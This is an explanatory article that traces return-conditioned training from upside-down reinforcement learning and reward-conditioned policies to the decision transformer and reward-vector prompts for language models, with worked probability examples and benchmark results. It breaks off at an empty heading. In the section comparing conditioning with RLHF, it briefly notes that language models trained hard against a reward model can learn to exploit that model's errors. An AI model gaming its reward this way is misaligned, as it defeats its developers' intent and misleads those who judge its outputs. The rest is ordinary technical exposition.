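# From return-conditioned reinforcement learning to reward scores in language model prompts

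## What it means to condition a model on a score

Return-conditioned training is a method of machine learning in which a model sees, next to each past output, the score which that output earned, and learns to predict the output from the input and the score together. Once training is over, the user writes in the score they want. For a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the input can look like this:

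> How do I get rid of a wasps' nest in my attic? Helpfulness score: 2.0. Harmlessness score: 1.5.

An input like this is called a reward-vector prompt, and its two numbers are target scores. The model should respond with the sort of reply that earned about those scores in its training data. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shifts and rescales each score so that the average reply in the training data scores 0 and a reply one standard deviation better scores 1.0.

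The method comes from research on games and simulated robots, where upside-down reinforcement learning made the desired score an input in 2019 and the decision transformer turned it into a token in 2021. Quark applied the idea to language models in 2022. A year later, researchers added labels for good and bad text to pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Prompts with several scores came soon after. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the good and bad labels with a vocabulary of several hundred features. The form of the score changed at nearly every step, but the underlying calculation stayed much the same and kept some of its weaknesses.

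### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try actions and scoring the results. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain its vocabulary by comparison with supervised learning, where a model learns to match inputs to known correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, its input is the state, and its prediction is the action. After each action, the environment supplies a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The episode ends at a final state, and the return is the sum of the rewards from the whole episode.

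A simulated robot may take hundreds of actions in one episode. A language model can be treated more simply, with the question as the state and the whole reply as the action. The episode then lasts one step, so the reward and the return are the same number. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of these models in physics, also takes this approach.

A programmer can write a robot's reward function by hand, for instance as distance covered, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. Developers therefore train a reward model to score texts as people would. People pick the better of two replies to the same question, and training pushes the score r of the chosen reply above the score of the rejected one. The usual loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because this loss depends only on the difference between the two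 scores, the reward model would fit the comparisons equally well if ten were added to every score. A raw score of 2.0 therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the scale.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on chosen example replies, raising the probability of each next token in them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method it is named after, RLHF, in three steps. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and then let the language model generate replies and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now counts it as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

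Return-conditioned training uses scores from reinforcement learning but trains the model as in supervised fine-tuning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the loss as the sum of −log π(action | state, return) over all the recorded steps, where π is the policy. Without the return, this loss would train the policy simply to imitate the data. Users choose a target score only when they run the trained model, and they can choose a different one each time.

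### Bayes' rule and three replies

Suppose the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. Minimising that loss then leads to a definite result: for each input and score, the model gives every output the share it had among the recorded outputs with that input and that score. Bayes' rule splits this share into parts:

p(output | input, score) = p(output | input) × p(score | input, output) / p(score | input)

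The factor p(output | input) is the probability that the source of the data, whether a person or an earlier model, would produce this output regardless of score. The factor p(score | input, output) is the probability that the output earns that score. The denominator is the same for every output and makes the probabilities add up to one, so the left side is proportional to the product of these two factors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the identity for control tasks and describe the resulting policy as a reweighting of the behaviour in the data. When scores are continuous, probability densities replace probabilities, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

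In this invented example of the reweighting, a base model gives one of three replies to the question about the wasps' nest: a vague one with probability 0.6, a decent one with probability 0.3 or an excellent one with probability 0.1. Raters mark each reply as high or low, and they do not always agree. The vague reply has a 0.1 chance of a high score, the decent reply 0.4 and the excellent reply 0.9. Real raters also disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 per cent in two RLHF projects.

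Multiplying gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, which add up to 0.27. Dividing each product by that sum gives about 0.22 for the vague reply, 0.44 for the decent one and 0.33 for the excellent one. Although the user asked for a high score, the decent reply is still the most likely, because the base model produced it three times as often as the excellent one and it had a reasonable chance of a high score. The average chance of a high score rises from 0.27 to 0.50. A system that always picked the excellent reply would reach 0.90.

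Conditioning changes the proportions of outputs already in the data rather than searching for the best one. The vague reply keeps more than a fifth of the probability only because it was common and raters sometimes happened to score it highly. In tasks with many steps, this becomes the luck problem, the error of crediting an action for a high return that chance produced.

The user can shift the model further towards excellent replies by asking for a rarer score. Suppose the raters also have a "top" mark, which the vague reply earns with probability 0.001, the decent reply with 0.02 and the excellent reply with 0.5. Conditioning on "top" gives the excellent reply a probability of about 0.88. But fewer than 6 in 100 of the base model's replies earn that mark, so the model has far fewer examples to learn what "top" means from. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain outputs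 with the requested score, and a more ambitious target usually has less of it. If the base model never writes a particular reply, the formula gives that reply zero probability whatever the target. A real neural network may generalise a little past its examples, though Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best episodes in the data impose a basic limit on what the method can achieve.

### Filtering and maximising

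A simpler way to use scores is to throw away the poor outputs and fine-tune on the rest. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) counts STaR and ReST, two well-known training methods for language models, as examples. In the three-reply example, the filter keeps 6 vague, 12 decent and 9 excellent replies out of every 100 generated. A model that imitates those 27 replies gives the three kinds probabilities of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33, the same as before.

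For a single target score, therefore, filtering and conditioning aim at the same distribution. Filtering discards the other 73 replies and yields a model with one way of behaving, whereas conditioning also trains on them, under the label "low". When asked for a low score, the conditioned model gives the vague reply about 74 per cent of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the two approaches for control tasks. A filter that keeps the top tenth of the episodes leaves only that tenth to learn from, while a return-conditioned model can also use information about the environment from the poor episodes. But the return-conditioned model has a harder function to learn, because its behaviour must vary with the score, and this may require a larger model and cancel part of the gain. They expect conditioning to work better where the poor episodes still hold useful information.

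Either method can be repeated. In an online round, the model generates new outputs, a scorer scores them, and the model trains on the result. One pass over a fixed set of data does not make the excellent reply the most likely. If the filtered model writes new replies and the raters filter those again, the probabilities move to 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60, and the excellent reply becomes the most likely.

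Reinforcement learning instead aims to maximise the expected reward. If the reward is the chance of a high mark, the solution is to give the excellent reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, the optimum is one output repeated every time, or a few outputs if several tie for the best score. They point to losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

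RLHF guards against the collapse with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

p(output | input) is proportional to base probability × exp(reward / β)

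To prove this, let Z be the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution just given. The first term does not depend on the new model, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are the same. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for agents that act over many steps.

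| | Vague reply | Decent reply | Excellent reply | Average chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Conditioning on "high", or one round of filtering | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two rounds of filtering | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Maximising with a KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maximising without a penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

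The formula for the penalised optimum is Bayes' rule with exp(reward / β) replacing the chance of earning the score. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, RLHF would give the same probabilities as conditioning (0.22, 0.44 and 0.33). Lowering β to one half squares the chances, which has the same effect as two rounds of filtering. A developer who uses reinforcement learning can therefore choose β to set how strongly the model favours high rewards, and that choice is fixed for every later user. With conditioning, the user picks the target score after training, and how strongly it affects the output depends on the data.

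Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the equivalence. They argue that the penalty, more than the pursuit of reward, accounts for the success of RLHF, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The equivalence does not fully support this, since it describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum. They concede that their view does not yet explain how reward grows with distance from the base model during actual training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a given distance. The case against unlimited maximising is better supported, because a reward model only approximates what people want, and language models trained hard against one can learn to exploit its errors.

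### Two scores at once

The identity also holds when the score consists of several numbers. With two rewards, p(score | input, output) is the probability that an output earns both target scores. However, "best" no longer has a single meaning, because the two rewards can rank outputs differently.

Take four possible answers to the question about the wasps' nest, with made-up scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
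|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for using insecticide, without warnings | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Instructions with protective clothing and advice on when to stop | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| "Call a pest controller" | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Rambling general advice about wasps | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The rambling reply is a poor choice for anyone who cares about these two scores, since the instructions with protective clothing score higher on both. Among the other three replies, a more helpful one is always less harmless. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can be raised without lowering another. The best of the three depends on the user's preference weights, numbers that set how much each reward counts. With equal weights, the best reply is the instructions with protective clothing. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, it is the bare insecticide instructions,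 and with the opposite weights it is the pest controller. Researchers usually draw the front from a model's average scores over many test questions, with one point for each setting of the weights.

Coverage is also harder to get with two scores. If one reply in ten is very helpful, one in ten is very harmless, and the two qualities are independent, one in a hundred is both. If they conflict, fewer are. A user who asks about the wasps' nest with targets of 2.0 and 1.5 is requesting a point beyond the front of these four replies. If those replies were all the training data, the denominator in Bayes' rule would be zero for that pair of scores, and the identity would be undefined. The model's reply would then depend on how it happened to generalise from the pairs it had seen.

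## 2019: reward becomes a command in upside-down reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning methods use an action-value function, which takes a state and an action and predicts the return that will follow. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead made the desired return an input and the action the output. It also added a second input, the horizon, which is the number of time steps within which the agent should collect that return. Together, the desired return and the horizon form a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm and tested it.

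In reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good its action was but not which action would have been best. Barto and Dietterich therefore wrote in 2004, in a passage that Srivastava and colleagues quote, that there was in general no way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. Upside-down reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the return as a command. If a simulated spacecraft crashes and the return is −150, its actions are a correct example of how to follow the command "get −150", even though they are a poor example of how to land safely.

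### Relabelling experience in hindsight

Relabelling an old episode with a goal it happened to fulfil was already an established trick. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) studied agents whose destination keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. Her algorithm estimates how many steps would remain to each possible goal after each action. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes "all-goals updating", in which the algorithm revises its estimates for all goals after every move, including those the robot was not heading for. A step towards the kitchen therefore also improves the estimates for reaching the post room. With this addition, the method needed about a tenth as much data to learn to reach changing goals as Q-learning, a standard way of learning action values.

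Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, tried the idea with a neural network in a small grid world with 5,728 possible goals. Their agent learned to reach all of them in about 3 million steps. A comparison agent that learned only about the goal it was pursuing mastered hardly any.

The best-known version is hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues explain in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. Their algorithm relabels each episode by storing it a second time with a goal that it did reach. They tested it on a row of n bits, where the agent flips one bit per step to match a target pattern and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it does. A deep Q-network, which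 learns action values with a neural network, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it.

In both cases the relabelled data went into an ordinary reinforcement learning method that predicted values for each goal. Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps the relabelling but does not predict values. It also relabels episodes with their returns, so they can be ranked from bad to good. Schmidhuber hoped that a network trained on the returns in its data would generalise to higher returns.

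### The behaviour function

Srivastava and colleagues give the name behaviour function to the model that turns commands into actions. It is a conditional probability:

B(action, state, desired return, horizon) = P(action | state, return over the horizon = desired return)

This is the share from Bayes' rule in the previous section, with a horizon added. For a small set of recorded episodes, one can compute it by counting the stretches with the given state, horizon and return, and taking the fraction that began with the action.

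Their toy environment has four states, s0 to s3. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 with a reward of 2, and action a2 leads to s2 with a reward of 1. From s1, action a3 leads to s3 with a reward of −1. Counting over all possible episodes gives this table:

| State | Desired return | Horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

The horizon matters in the second and third rows. To get a return of 1 in one step, the agent takes a2, but to get it in two steps, the agent takes a1 and then loses a point on the way to s3. If a2 also earned 2, the command "2 in one step" would fit both a1 and a2, and each would have probability one half.

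Counting fails in larger environments because the records seldom contain a stretch with exactly the right state, return and horizon. A neural network therefore approximates the table and fills in the gaps. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit. To make a training example, the algorithm picks two moments in a past episode and adds up the rewards between them. It then trains the network to predict the action at the first moment from the state at that moment, the sum of the rewards and the number of steps between the two moments. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in place of the neural network.

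Any two moments in an episode can mark the start and end of a training example, so Schmidhuber calculates that one episode of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only stretches that ran to the end of an episode. This discarded much of the data, but the network had fewer kinds of command to learn, and only the return up to the end of the episode mattered in their tests.

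Schmidhuber allowed commands other than exact returns, such as "more than this much reward" or "finish in this place". Any property that a program can compute from a past episode can serve as a label for it. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested commands for a return greater than, less than or equal to a given number. Agents could learn to follow them in two simple tasks, choosing among six slot machines and balancing a pole on a cart.

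### How the agent reaches higher returns

Nothing in the training loss favours a high return, because the network only learns which actions went with which results. Srivastava and colleagues push the agent upwards through the choice of data and commands:

1. The agent plays 30 or 50 episodes with random actions and stores them in a replay buffer.
2. The network trains on stretches of the episodes in the buffer.
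3. The algorithm selects some of the episodes with the highest returns and computes the mean M and the standard deviation S of those returns. It draws new desired returns at random between M and M + S, and takes the average length of the selected episodes as the horizon.
4. The agent plays 20 episodes under these exploratory commands. The buffer keeps only the best episodes so far, between 50 and 600 of them depending on the task, and the process returns to step 2.

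If the selected episodes have a mean return of 150 and a standard deviation of 30, the next commands will specify returns between 150 and 180. Some of the new episodes will have higher returns than most of those in the buffer, either because the network generalised well or because a random action turned out well. These episodes replace weaker ones and raise M for the next pass. Each pass is an online round that combines the filtering and conditioning of the three-reply example. Because the filter removes weaker episodes, the agent sees low returns only early in training and may become unreliable when given a command for a low return.

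The command also changes within an episode. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and shortens the horizon by one step. If an agent with the command "200 in 300 steps" receives a reward of 5, its next command is "195 in 299 steps". A reward of −5 would raise the desired return to 205. In the spacecraft task, a run of negative rewards could raise the desired return beyond what the agent could achieve, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it during evaluation at an estimate of the highest possible return. They started evaluation with a desired return of M, the lower end of the exploratory range.

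### Results on four control tasks

Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with five established reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN and A2C on tasks with discrete actions, and TRPO, PPO and DDPG on tasks with continuous actions. They tuned every algorithm for each task and ran it 20 times. They then repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with all the rewards in an episode moved to its last step.

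| Task | Result with normal rewards | Result with all reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft on a pad | Solved, with an average return above 200; similar to DQN, behind A2C | Kept much of its performance; only a carefully tuned A2C also did well |
| TakeCover: dodge fireballs in a room | Well ahead of DQN and A2C | – |
| Swimmer: move a three-part robot through thick fluid | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG | Kept much of its performance |
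| InvertedDoublePendulum: balance a two-part pole on a cart | Slower than the others; some runs failed | Improved, and came close to PPO with normal rewards |

Other methods had already solved these tasks, and Srivastava and colleagues describe their five comparison algorithms as precursors of the state of the art. The results therefore show that a simple new method performs about as well as older ones on easy problems. The delayed-reward tests are more informative. Methods that learn values step by step have to propagate a final reward back through the episode, whereas hindsight labelling immediately attaches the full return to the first action.

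To test whether agents follow their commands, Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained LunarLander agent a range of desired returns and averaged the obtained return over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, even though most of the later training had used episodes with returns close to the maximum. This means that the obtained return rose steadily with the desired return, but not necessarily that the two were equal.

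Other agents followed commands less reliably. Two agents trained on the delayed-reward version of LunarLander differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. One followed its commands closely, but the other scored more than 200 for most requests and scored lower only when the request was very low. In TakeCover, where monsters appear and shoot at random, higher requests made the results more variable without raising their average much.

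### Networks that ignore the command

Srivastava and colleagues first joined the state and the command into one list of numbers and fed it to an ordinary network. Results varied so much between runs that they found it extremely difficult to choose good settings. They explain that such a network can easily reduce its training loss while giving the command very little weight, especially early on, when the episodes in the buffer resemble one another. The network then imitates the data as a whole, and changing the desired return has little effect.

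Their remedy was to multiply by the command. In the gated version, one layer of the network computes

output = f(V × state + q) × σ(U × command + p)

where U, V, p and q are learned numbers, f is a standard nonlinear function and σ again gives values between 0 and 1. The command thus sets a volume control on every feature that the layer extracts from the state. In the bilinear version, the command determines the weights that the layer applies to the state. Both made training more reliable. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the training objective alone is not enough, and that the network's design must make the action depend strongly on the command in every state.

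These layers make the command harder to ignore, but a network can still learn a gate whose values barely change with the command. The network chosen for delayed-reward LunarLander, where the agent failed to follow its commands, already had a gated layer.

### Hindsight and chance

Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that hindsight data do not yield optimal behaviour in stochastic environments, where the same action can have different results. A past episode shows that its actions can produce a certain return, but not how often they do.

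A game with two moves shows the luck problem in its simplest form. The safe move always earns 6, and the gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so an agent given the command "10" will always gamble, for an average return of 1. The method did not seem to suffer from this problem in the four tasks. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that, where chance plays a limited part, the agent can recover by reacting to the state and reward it gets. They also chose evaluation commands on the assumption that returns achieved before could be achieved again. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) later proved that the method can diverge in such environments.

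Schmidhuber had already considered chance in his report and offered two remedies. One is to label each action with its estimated expected reward instead of the reward it actually earned. In the game above, the gamble would be labelled 1 and the safe move 6, so the command "6" would produce the better move and no action would be labelled 10. But this brings back the reward estimates that the method was meant to avoid, and if chance also affects the next state, it needs the dynamic programming of traditional reinforcement learning. The other remedy is to add the time step to the input, so that the network can tie a lucky reward to the moment it occurred. The network would then have to learn when the exact time matters and when to ignore it, so its success would depend on how well it generalises.

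### Reward-Conditioned Policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), at the University of California, Berkeley, developed nearly the same method at the same time. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, they also label past actions with their results, train a network on them and collect new data with higher targets. Jaeger and Geiger group all three 2019 papers under the name upside-down reinforcement learning.

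Kumar and colleagues supply a derivation that shows where the improvement comes from. They look for the distribution of episodes with the highest average return that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the existing data. The solution has the same exponential form as the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty:

new p(episode, return) is proportional to old p(episode, return) × exp(return / β)

Each side splits into the probability of the return and the probability of the episode given that return. The exponential depends only on the return, so the second part stays as it was:

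new p(episode | return) = old p(episode | return)

new p(return) is proportional to old p(return) × exp(return / β)

Supervised training handles the first line. All the improvement comes from the second, choosing higher targets. Srivastava and colleagues drew targets from a range between M and M + S, and Kumar and colleagues drew them from a bell curve centred near the highest values in the buffer. The derivation assumes that the environment responds the same way whichever return one selects. The gambling game breaks that assumption, because the gamble succeeded in every recorded episode that earned 10 but will succeed only one time in ten in future.

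Their first variant, RCP-R, conditions on the return still to come, with later rewards counting slightly less. The second, RCP-A, conditions on the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected:

A(state, action) = Q(state, action) − V(state)

Q is the expected return after taking that action in that state, and V is the expected return from the state before an action is chosen. Suppose a spacecraft close to the pad usually ends with a return of 200, but a clumsy manoeuvre lowers that to 190. The advantage of the manoeuvre is −10. If a tumbling spacecraft usually ends with −100 and a good correction raises that to 50, the advantage is +150. A target of "better than usual" makes sense in almost any state, unlike a target return of 190, which makes no sense for the tumbling craft.

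RCP-A must train a second network to predict V, and Schmidhuber had wanted to do without such predictions. Using the advantage also doesn't remove the luck problem. Kumar and colleagues estimate Q from the return that actually followed, so a lucky return still gives its action a high advantage. If the two moves in the gambling game are equally common in the data, V is 3.5. A winning gamble then has an advantage of 6.5, while the safe move has an advantage of only 2.5.

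In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, RCP-A did better than RCP-R on all four benchmark tasks. It beat TRPO and did about as well as PPO or better, but the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, such as soft actor-critic, did better than it. On LunarLander it reached a return of 238. Kumar and colleagues compared this with around 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, but Srivastava and colleagues report more than 200 in their revised paper. They also warn against comparing numbers across studies with different code and test procedures.

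They also identify a specific flaw in RCP-R. During training, the label shrinks as an episode goes on because less reward remains. When the agent acts, however, RCP-R keeps its initial target for the whole episode. In a game that gives 1 point per step for 100 steps, the network is trained on the final state with a target of 1 but receives that state with a target of 100 when the agent acts. RCP-A draws a new target at every step, and advantages do not shrink in this way, which may explain part of its lead.

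The two groups agree about the problem of the ignored command. Kumar and colleagues compared a network that received the target alongside the state with one that multiplied its layers by a representation of the target. Multiplication worked better for both variants on both simulated robots they tested, and the returns and advantages obtained with it were mostly close to their targets.

Kumar and colleagues also trained both variants on fixed data, without letting the agent collect more. The data contained a million steps from a half-trained agent for each of two tasks. RCP-A outperformed the agent that produced the data. RCP-R, which conditions on return alone, did about as well as plain imitation.

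## 2021: the decision transformer makes the target return a token

Upside-down reinforcement learning gave a network the current state and a command, and the agent collected its own data as it learned. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) kept the desired return as an input but used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT and most other language models. The transformer was trained on episodes that other agents had already recorded. Learning from a fixed set of episodes, without trying new actions, is called offline reinforcement learning.

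### From an episode to a sequence

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. To train a transformer on control tasks in the same way, Chen and colleagues write an episode as

R1, s1, a1, R2, s2, a2, …, RT, sT, aT

where s1 is the first state, a1 is the first action and R1 is the first return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. They chose the return-to-go over the plain reward because actions should depend on the return the user wants in future, and past rewards do not specify that.

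A learned linear layer, rather than a vocabulary lookup, turns the return, a single number, into a vector of 128 numbers. Other layers do the same for the state and the action. The model then adds the same time-step vector to all three tokens of a step. The transformer applies self-attention, which means that at each position it computes weights for the current and earlier tokens and uses them to combine the tokens' information. A mask hides all later tokens. At the position of s2, for example, the model can use R1, s1, a1, R2 and s2, and training adjusts it to predict a2. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded action if the actions are discrete, such as joystick moves, and the squared error if they are continuous, such as motor forces. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

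The model receives only the last K steps, with K set to 20 for most robot tasks and to 30 or 50 for Atari games. Chen and colleagues regard this history and the architecture as the main practical differences from the 2019 methods, and they compare Kumar and colleagues' method to a decision transformer with K = 1. On Atari, cutting the history to one step lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. The data come from an agent at many stages of learning, and the history may help by indicating which stage the model is imitating.

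### Three steps of an episode

Suppose a recorded episode earned rewards of 1, 0 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 4, 3 and 3, so the training sequence is 4, s1, a1, 3, s2, a2, 3, s3, a3. When the trained model acts, the future rewards are unknown. The user therefore chooses the first return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. With a target of 10, an episode might go like this:

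| Step | Input | Output | Reward | Next return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, s1 | a1 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 2 | 10, s1, a1, 8, s2 | a2 | −1 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| 3 | 10, s1, a1, 8, s2, a2, 9, s3 | a3 | 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

If the episode ended here, the agent would have earned 5 of the 10 points requested.

Chen and colleagues compare this procedure to prompting a language model. The user picks a level of skill by choosing the return tokens, which the paper describes as "acting as a prompt for generation". Given a high return, a decision transformer produces the actions that followed high returns in its data, much as a language model continues a text the way similar texts in its training data continued. The paper also notes that when a language model writes text to fit a label, the label usually stays the same throughout, whereas the return-to-go changes after every reward. When a whole reply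 counts as one action, there are no intermediate rewards to subtract, so Quark, which built on this work in 2022, could place a fixed reward token before the text.

### Tests on games and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues compared their model mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns action values from fixed data and keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions with little evidence in the data. They also compared it with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without regard to return.

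The Atari experiments used 500,000 of the 50 million steps that a deep Q-network took while learning each game, or 1 per cent. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional player. The last column of the table gives the result of cloning only the best tenth of the data.

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
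| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Cloning used the same transformer without the returns, so the difference between the first and third columns should show what the return token contributes. The decision transformer had the higher average in three of the four games. But Chen and colleagues trained each model only three times, and the results varied so much that the ranges overlap in every game. In Breakout, the standard deviation was 97.5 for the decision transformer and 61.7 for cloning.

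The second set of tests used D4RL, a collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. The tests covered three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker), with three datasets for each. "Medium" data come from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert, "medium-replay" data come from an agent's training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert episodes. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, CQL 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4. These averages exclude Reacher, a fourth task that Chen and colleagues added.

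The lead over CQL did not hold up. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) explain in *RvS* that these scores come from an earlier version of the datasets, with problems that a later version fixed, and are no longer comparable. When they ran CQL on the newer version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets.

The results with delayed rewards were clearer. Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in the Hopper data to the last step of each episode. On the medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Upside-down reinforcement learning had gained the same advantage by labelling every action with the full return.

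### Does the return token do more than filter?

Asking for a high return might simply make the model imitate the best episodes. To test this, Chen and colleagues introduced percentile behaviour cloning, which clones only the top X per cent of the data, ranked by episode return. They set X to 10, 25, 40 and 100. On the medium and medium-replay data for the three robots and Reacher, the decision transformer averaged 56.1, compared with 56.7 for cloning the top 10 per cent and 39.5 for cloning everything.

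The two methods also performed almost equally well in Key-to-Door, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to receive a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, a policy cloned from the successful episodes reached the reward 95.1 per cent of the time, the decision transformer 94.6 per cent and CQL 13.3 per cent. This agrees with the three-reply calculation, in which filtering and conditioning on a single high score gave the same probabilities.

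On Atari, however, cloning the top tenth did badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that, when data are scarce, the decision transformer gains by learning from all the episodes, including those far from the requested return. Part of the gap is simply due to the amount of data, since a tenth of the Atari data is only 50,000 steps. Cloning all the data without using returns scored 138.9 in Breakout, nearly five times as much as cloning the top tenth.

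Chen and colleagues do not regard percentile cloning as a realistic competitor, because finding the best percentage requires test runs in the environment. But someone also has to choose the decision transformer's target return. Chen's team set it to about the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. For most robots they used expert-level returns, but they found that half of that worked better for HalfCheetah. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 comparison of methods, likewise counts the target return as a setting that can make tuning considerably more work when nobody knows a good value.

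### Requested and obtained returns

To test whether the return token does more than select the best episodes, Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and measured the agent's average return. Target and return were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, targets above the best return in the data also produced returns above it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, the model's Seaquest score was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so the best return it exceeded was low.

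Emmons and colleagues got a much less regular result with a simpler network. They trained it on the medium-expert data for Walker, where the returns form two clusters. Whatever the target, the agent's return fell near one of these clusters. A target of 100 gave a return of about 70, and a target of 110 gave about 105.

Differences in the data probably explain much of this contrast. Chen and colleagues ran their robot tests on medium-replay data, which record an agent improving gradually and so include many levels of performance. The medium-expert data have few examples between the two clusters. A model trained on data with good coverage at the top and bottom of a range may therefore still be unable to follow targets in the middle.

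### What RvS found to matter

To find out which parts of reinforcement learning via supervised learning (RvS) were essential, Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary two-layer network. It received the current state and the target, without any history. On the nine D4RL datasets, their return-conditioned version averaged 71.7, compared with 74.7 for the decision transformer and 74.0 for cloning the best tenth of the episodes. On these robot tasks, neither the transformer nor the return token offered much advantage over cloning the best episodes.

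Network size did matter, and the best networks were generally larger than those commonly used for reinforcement learning and imitation, presumably because one network had to represent the behaviour for every target. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small set of human demonstrations but hurt on some other tasks. Prediction error on held-out data was a poor guide to these choices. In a simulated kitchen, settings with nearly the same error produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Emmons and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including Kumar and colleagues' tests on fixed data, had not explored the right combination of capacity and regularisation.

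The choice of target mattered even more. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a given place in a maze, and few or none of the recorded episodes show the complete route, so success depends on stitching. A network conditioned on the goal's location averaged 53.5, compared with 25.6 for one conditioned on return and 19.8 for a decision transformer. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a location helps the network generalise because it carries spatial information. However, a user can only specify such a goal if they know what earns reward in the task.

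### Choosing the target automatically

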